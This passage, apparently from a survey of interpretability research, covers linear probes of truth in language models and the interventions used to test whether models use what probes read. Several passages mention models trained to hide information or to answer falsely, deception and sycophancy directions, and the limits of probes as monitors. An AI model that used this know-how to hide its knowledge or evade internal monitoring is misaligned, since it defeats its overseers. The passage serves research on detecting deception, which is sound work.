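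Anyone who can read a model's activations can usually read its logits too, so the logit margin with a fitted threshold is an easy first test. Adding solved examples to the prompt is another. A probe adds information if it still does better than these tests on new questions, after controls for the visible text and the plausibility of the answer. This is most likely when the model's outputs are unreliable in a way that a new threshold cannot fix, such as when the model has been trained to hide information. Even then, asking the question differently may work better than a probe, as it did with some of the secret-keeping models.

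Errors that a model makes consistently are the hardest to detect. The probe in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* did not detect them, and majority voting can't either, because the wrong answer is the most common one. Gekhman and colleagues' probe sometimes ranked the right answer first even when the model never produced it, but using this extra knowledge in practice requires a person or another system to propose that answer. Using the probe to choose among the model's own 1,000 samples raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, compared with 22.0% for majority voting. With the reference answer added to the candidates, accuracy rose to 32.0%.

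## Interventions: whether the model uses what the probe reads

Gekhman and colleagues' probe could sometimes pick out a correct answer that the model never gave. The model may itself distinguish correct answers from wrong ones but fail to act on the distinction, or the distinction may be available only to someone reading the activations from outside. The probe's accuracy is the same in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers change the activations along the probe's direction and check whether the output changes.

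### What it takes to have an algorithm

Halpern and colleagues faced a version of this problem in 1994, so they included the algorithm an agent actually uses in its local state. Otherwise, the agent would count as having a correct algorithm for any fact, because either "always Yes" or "always No" gives the right answer, even if the agent could not tell which one does. They describe the algorithm as the agent's "knowing how" and the data as its "knowing that".

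Linear probes raise the same problem on a larger scale. If a model has 4,096 numbers per activation, and none of its activations for 1,000 statements is a weighted sum of the others, then for every way of labeling the statements true or false, some weight vector reproduces the labels exactly. This includes the correct labeling, so a direction that classifies all 1,000 statements correctly exists even if the model's weights are random. The researcher finds this direction using labels that the model doesn't have. If the probe also works on new statements, the researcher chose a good direction, but the model has the algorithm only if its later layers use that direction.

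### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein make this a condition for belief in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. They propose four standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the decoded answers are mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs.
- Coherence: the answers respect logic, extend to combinations such as "A and B", and survive rephrasing.
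- Uniformity: the same way of decoding works across subjects.
- Use: the model relies on the representation, in the way one relies on a belief, to determine its output.

Tests on held-out statements, negations and new subjects bear on the first three criteria. Testing whether the model uses a representation requires an intervention, and this is harder for representations of truth than for those of grammar. If a researcher edits a model's representation of the word "People" from plural to singular, the next word should change from "are" to "is". Editing a belief has no such fixed effect on the output, because honest and deceptive models both benefit from accurate beliefs but write different things.

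The most direct test is to change the model's representation of a statement and then ask it whether the statement is true. A more demanding test is to check whether the change also affects the model's other answers. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that recommends an umbrella for a rainy day. If an edit makes it represent "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, and it then recommends a newspaper instead, its advice depended on that representation.

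### How an intervention works

Let h be an activation and d a direction of length 1. There are three common interventions:

- Addition replaces h with h + αd, where α sets the strength.
- Removal replaces h with h − (h·d)d, which leaves nothing along d.
- Patching replaces h, or its component along d, with the value from another prompt.

The model then computes its remaining layers as usual. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) uses addition and removal in opposite tests. Adding a truth direction to a false statement should change the model's answer from "No" to "Yes", and removing it from a true statement should change "Yes" to "No". Removal can also test whether a task depends on a feature. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes an experiment by Yanai Elazar and colleagues, who found a feature's direction with a linear probe, removed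 it, and measured how much the model's performance changed.

An accurate probe can fail these tests if it reads a copy of the truth value that the model doesn't use. Suppose a statement with truth value t = ±1 has activation h = (t, t), but the model's later layers read only the first number. Their output is r·h with r = (1, 0), where a positive value means "True". The probe (0, 1) reads the second number and classifies every statement correctly. Adding 2 × (0, 1) to the activation of a false statement, (−1, −1), gives (−1, 1), which the probe classifies as true, but the model still answers "False". The model's answer changes to "True" if we instead add 2 × (1, 0), which gives (1, −1).

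Adding αd changes a linear output by α(r·d), where r is the direction the later layers read. The effect therefore depends on how well d lines up with r, not on the probe's accuracy. Real layers are not linear, but the same is approximately true for small changes.

### Making false statements count as true

Marks and Tegmark first used patching to find where to intervene. They gave Llama 2 13B a prompt that ended by asking whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" is true. They then copied in activations from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", one layer and token at a time. The activations that changed the answer most were at the city's name, the end of the statement, and the end of the prompt. They chose to intervene on those at the end of the statement, which seemed likely to store whether the whole statement was true.

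They then shifted these activations along the directions of their probes, scaling each shift so that it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. To measure the effect, they took the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". Suppose this difference averages 0.8 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and the shift raises the false ones to 0.5. The normalised effect is

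(0.5 + 0.6) / (0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 0.79,

where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model treats false statements just like true ones. The table shows results for Spanish translations, which none of these probes saw during fitting. Each cell gives the effect of making false statements look true, then of the reverse.

| Fitted on | Method | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negated cities | Difference of means | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.81 / 0.95 |
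| | Logistic regression | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.61 / 1.00 |
| | Contrast-consistent search | 0.31 / 0.73 | 0.55 / 0.96 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" | Difference of means | 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.66 / 1.03 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.07 / 0.13 | 0.54 / 1.02 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.68 / 0.27 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.18 / 0.46 |

The first row is good evidence that the models use something close to this direction when they judge statements. A probe's accuracy did not reliably predict how large an effect its direction had on the model. The probes fitted on number comparisons classified the translations almost perfectly, but adding their directions to the 13B model had little effect in some cases.

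The probes in the likely-text rows learned from text that states no facts. On some datasets they classified truth worse than chance, but the difference-of-means direction still had an effect of 0.70. Marks and Tegmark suggest that it had this effect because true translations are also the probable ones (the correlation is 0.95). A large effect therefore shows that the model responds to a direction, but it doesn't show that the direction represents truth.

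### Inference-time intervention

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used the same idea to make models more truthful. They fitted a probe to each attention head, a part of a layer that carries information from one token to another. They then selected the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and added ασθ to the output of each at every token the model generated. Here θ is the truth direction for that head, σ is the standard deviation of its activations along θ, and α is the strength of the intervention.

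They tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Their main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, because a model that always answered "I have no comment" would be perfectly truthful. The method raised the score from 32.5% to 65.1% for Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions.

On the original LLaMA-7B, Li and colleagues compared several directions, each at its best strength. The score was 30.5% without intervention, 31.2% with random directions, 33.4% with contrast-consistent search, 34.8% with the probes' own weight vectors and 42.3% with the difference of means. Although the best single probe was 83.3% accurate, adding the probes' weight vectors raised the score by only 4.3 points. The difference-of-means intervention also made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary web text,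 raising its loss from 2.16 to 2.41.

When each method could use 5% of the questions, putting solved examples in the prompt raised the score to 49.5%, compared with 43.5% for the intervention. Using both gave 51.4%.

A model can also use a representation of what somebody else believes. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Mistral-7B stories such as one about a barista who doesn't see a coworker swap the oat milk in a pitcher for almond milk. The model correctly identified what such a character believes 33% of the time. The researchers then added a direction for false statements that the character believes. Accuracy rose to 66%, while random directions left it at 33%. On stories where the character's belief was correct, adding the direction lowered accuracy from 95% to 85%. A representation can therefore pass a test of use without being the model's own belief, and a probe that reads what a human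 evaluator would conclude might also pass such a test.

### General and specific truth directions

The joint probe of Ying and colleagues worked across all their kinds of truth and lying, which makes its direction an obvious candidate for steering. They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

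log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

before and after adding a direction at layer 15. They compared a general direction, fitted on all domains together, with directions that remained informative about a single domain after they had removed the general ones.

The domain-specific directions raised the difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, multiplying the ratio of the two probabilities by about 1.05 and 0.93. They were largest where the model already strongly favored the correct answer, at about +0.10 and −0.11, and close to zero where it favored the wrong one. The useful directions mostly made wrong answers less likely without making correct ones more likely, so they reinforced answers the model could already give and did not reveal hidden ones.

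Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specialised directions, and that only the specialised ones affect the output. The sum would then be useful for monitoring but not for steering. The sycophancy result is consistent with this explanation, because adding the sycophancy direction did more harm than adding the general direction, which was partly fitted on sycophancy. But the test covered only factual questions, where directions from factual datasets have an advantage, so it does not show whether the general direction would do better at making a model less deceptive.

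### Repairing binding errors

A truth direction can at most push a model towards accepting or rejecting an answer. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) wrote a particular answer back into the activations. Their prompts list pairs of a noun and an action word, continue with irrelevant tokens, and end with a question about which action word belongs to one of the nouns. The researchers drew new pairs at random for every trial, so a model could not answer from facts learned in training.

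With eight pairs, a linear probe identified the correct word in about 32% of the trials that the models got wrong, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the listed words. The probe's output depended on the question as well as the list. When the researchers kept the list fixed and asked about each noun in turn, the probe identified the matching word about half of the time, averaged over the 16 models they tested, whereas a probe that used only the list would be right one time in eight.

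For the repair, they used six pairs and eight models. The method works as follows:

1. Compute the average activation μ for each action word, using separate trials.
2. On a new trial, let the probe choose a word c and the model choose a word e.
3. If the two agree, change nothing.
4. Otherwise, add half the length of h in the direction μ_c − μ_e, then run the remaining layers.

No step uses the correct answer. The table's last three columns show how many wrong answers the researchers fixed by pushing towards the probe's word, in a random direction, and towards the correct word, respectively.

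| Model | Accuracy before | After | Probe's word | Random | Correct word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32% | 75% | 67% | 8% | 94% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32% | 69% | 65% | 7% | 88% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 49% | 76% | 63% | 3% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36% | 47% | 29% | 6% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32% | 42% | 31% | 5% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 25% | 29% | 10% | 2% | 18% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 89% | 91% | 38% | 4% | 100% |
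| Qwen2.5-14B | 89% | 90% | 52% | 18% | 100% |

Accuracy rose in all eight models, by an average of 16.8 percentage points. The random pushes had the same length, so the repairs depended on the direction of the push, not just on disturbing the model. But following the probe sometimes turns a correct answer into a wrong one. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, only 64% of the answers that were right before the intervention stayed right.

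These repairs show that the activations contained the right word and that the output responds to changes at that layer. They don't show that the model was using what the probe read, since it had originally given a different answer on every repaired trial. The model and the probe together have an algorithm for the question, but the model alone lacked the step that selects the right word. Ravulapalli and colleagues tested one possible reason and found that the later layers had not become less sensitive to the direction on those trials.

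The result also depends on tuning. In a separate implementation with a fixed layer and strength, intervening with the probe's word corrected 25% to 59% of errors in four Pythia models, but at most 19% in four small models from other families. The researchers tested only one-token answers on this artificial task.

### Effects that the model would not normally produce

An intervention can change the output through a pathway that the model never uses on its own. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains how this happens using two kinds of direction: disconnected directions, which vary between prompts but have no effect on later layers, and dormant directions, which could affect the output but hardly vary.

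Suppose the first number in an activation is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but is disconnected, meaning that later layers ignore it. The second number is dormant, meaning that it is always 0, although later layers would turn a positive value into the answer "True". A true statement then has activation (1, 0) and a false one (−1, 0), and later layers process both in the same way. Patching only the component along (1, 1)/√2 from the true statement to the false one adds (1, 1) to the false statement's activation. This gives (0, 1), so the model answers "True". The model uses no direction for truth, but this result would make it seem to use the patched one.

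Patching the whole activation exposes the error. It changes (−1, 0) to (1, 0), so the second number stays at 0 and the output doesn't change. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) uses this control and cites a real example from the 2023 paper. Patching a misleading direction reduced a model's preference for the correct name in a sentence by 46.7%, while patching the entire component containing it gave −8% on the same measure. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues have replied that such effects can still be meaningful.

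Unusual activations are a poor warning sign of these cases. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range, sometimes harmlessly and sometimes not. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu (2026) planted hidden pathways in language models in order to know which interventions relied on them. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt. Two measures of how far an edited activation lay from natural ones had an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46 at detecting those interventions on a task about gender, and at most 0.62 on any task.

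Liu also tested a method that trains an intervention to produce a desired output. On the gender task, 81% to 100% of its successes came mainly through planted pathways. Difference-of-means directions should be less prone to this error, because researchers compute them without using the output. Marks and Tegmark's first experiment further supports their result, because copying whole activations at the end of the statement changed the answer.

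### Interventions that change nothing

A failed intervention can also have more than one explanation. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) fitted probes that predict whether a model's answer to a trivia question is wrong. They then added the probes' directions to the activations of seven models, at six strengths, and corrected no wrong answers. They suggest that the direction may accompany errors without causing them, or that changing one layer at one token may have been the wrong intervention.

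A third possibility is that the models had never learned the missing facts, which pushing them towards "correct" cannot supply. The smallest model answered only 13% of the questions correctly. But even random disturbances sometimes fix an answer, so the complete absence of corrections may mean that the intervention barely affected what the models wrote.

The best layer for reading a feature often differs from the best layer for changing it. In Llama 3.1 8B, Bajwa and Poesio detected sycophancy best at layer 19 but had the largest effect when they intervened at layers 6 to 10. The measured effect of an intervention also depends on which behavior is tested. In role-play scenarios, adding a deception direction made the model more likely to judge a transcript deceptive but hardly changed how deceptive its own replies were.

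An experiment's design can also hide an effect. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studies a model that answers falsely when it faces a rival, even though a probe can decode a truth direction perfectly from it. Adding that direction produced no truthful answers in 1,000 trials, so the rate of truthful answers is below 0.3% with 95% confidence at the strengths tested. The rate was already zero without the intervention, so the experiment could detect only an increase. Adding the direction with the same sign every time might also help on some questions and hurt on others, so the researchers ran a version that chose the sign for each question from the correct answer.

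In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 400 medical messages to Qwen 2.5 7B. Of these, 144 described a hazard, and the model missed 79 of them, although a linear probe separated hazardous from harmless messages with an AUROC of 0.982. The researchers then steered the model along the difference between detected and missed hazards. The strongest steering corrected 19 of the misses but turned 4 of the 65 correct detections into misses. Steering one tenth as strong corrected 5 misses, while steering in a random direction corrected 7. They did not steer along the probe's own direction, and the direction they used had a cosine of only 0.50 with the one that separates hazardous from harmless messages.

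Researchers can interpret a failed intervention only if they know that an intervention at the same place can succeed. In DeepSeek-Coder, even pushing towards the correct word repaired only 18% of the binding errors, so the probe is not the only cause of the poor result there. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, pushing towards the correct word repaired 94% and pushing towards the probe's word repaired 31%, which suggests that the probe's mistakes explain the failures in that model.

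*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) includes a control of this kind for truth. The researchers studied prompts on which Minerva-7B states a falsehood though it can state the truth elsewhere. A linear probe distinguished true from false premises with 0.77 accuracy. Removing the probe's direction corrected none of 25 such answers, but removing the false word's direction at the same layers and tokens corrected 11. Intervening at those layers could therefore change the false answers, but the answers did not depend on the direction the probe read.
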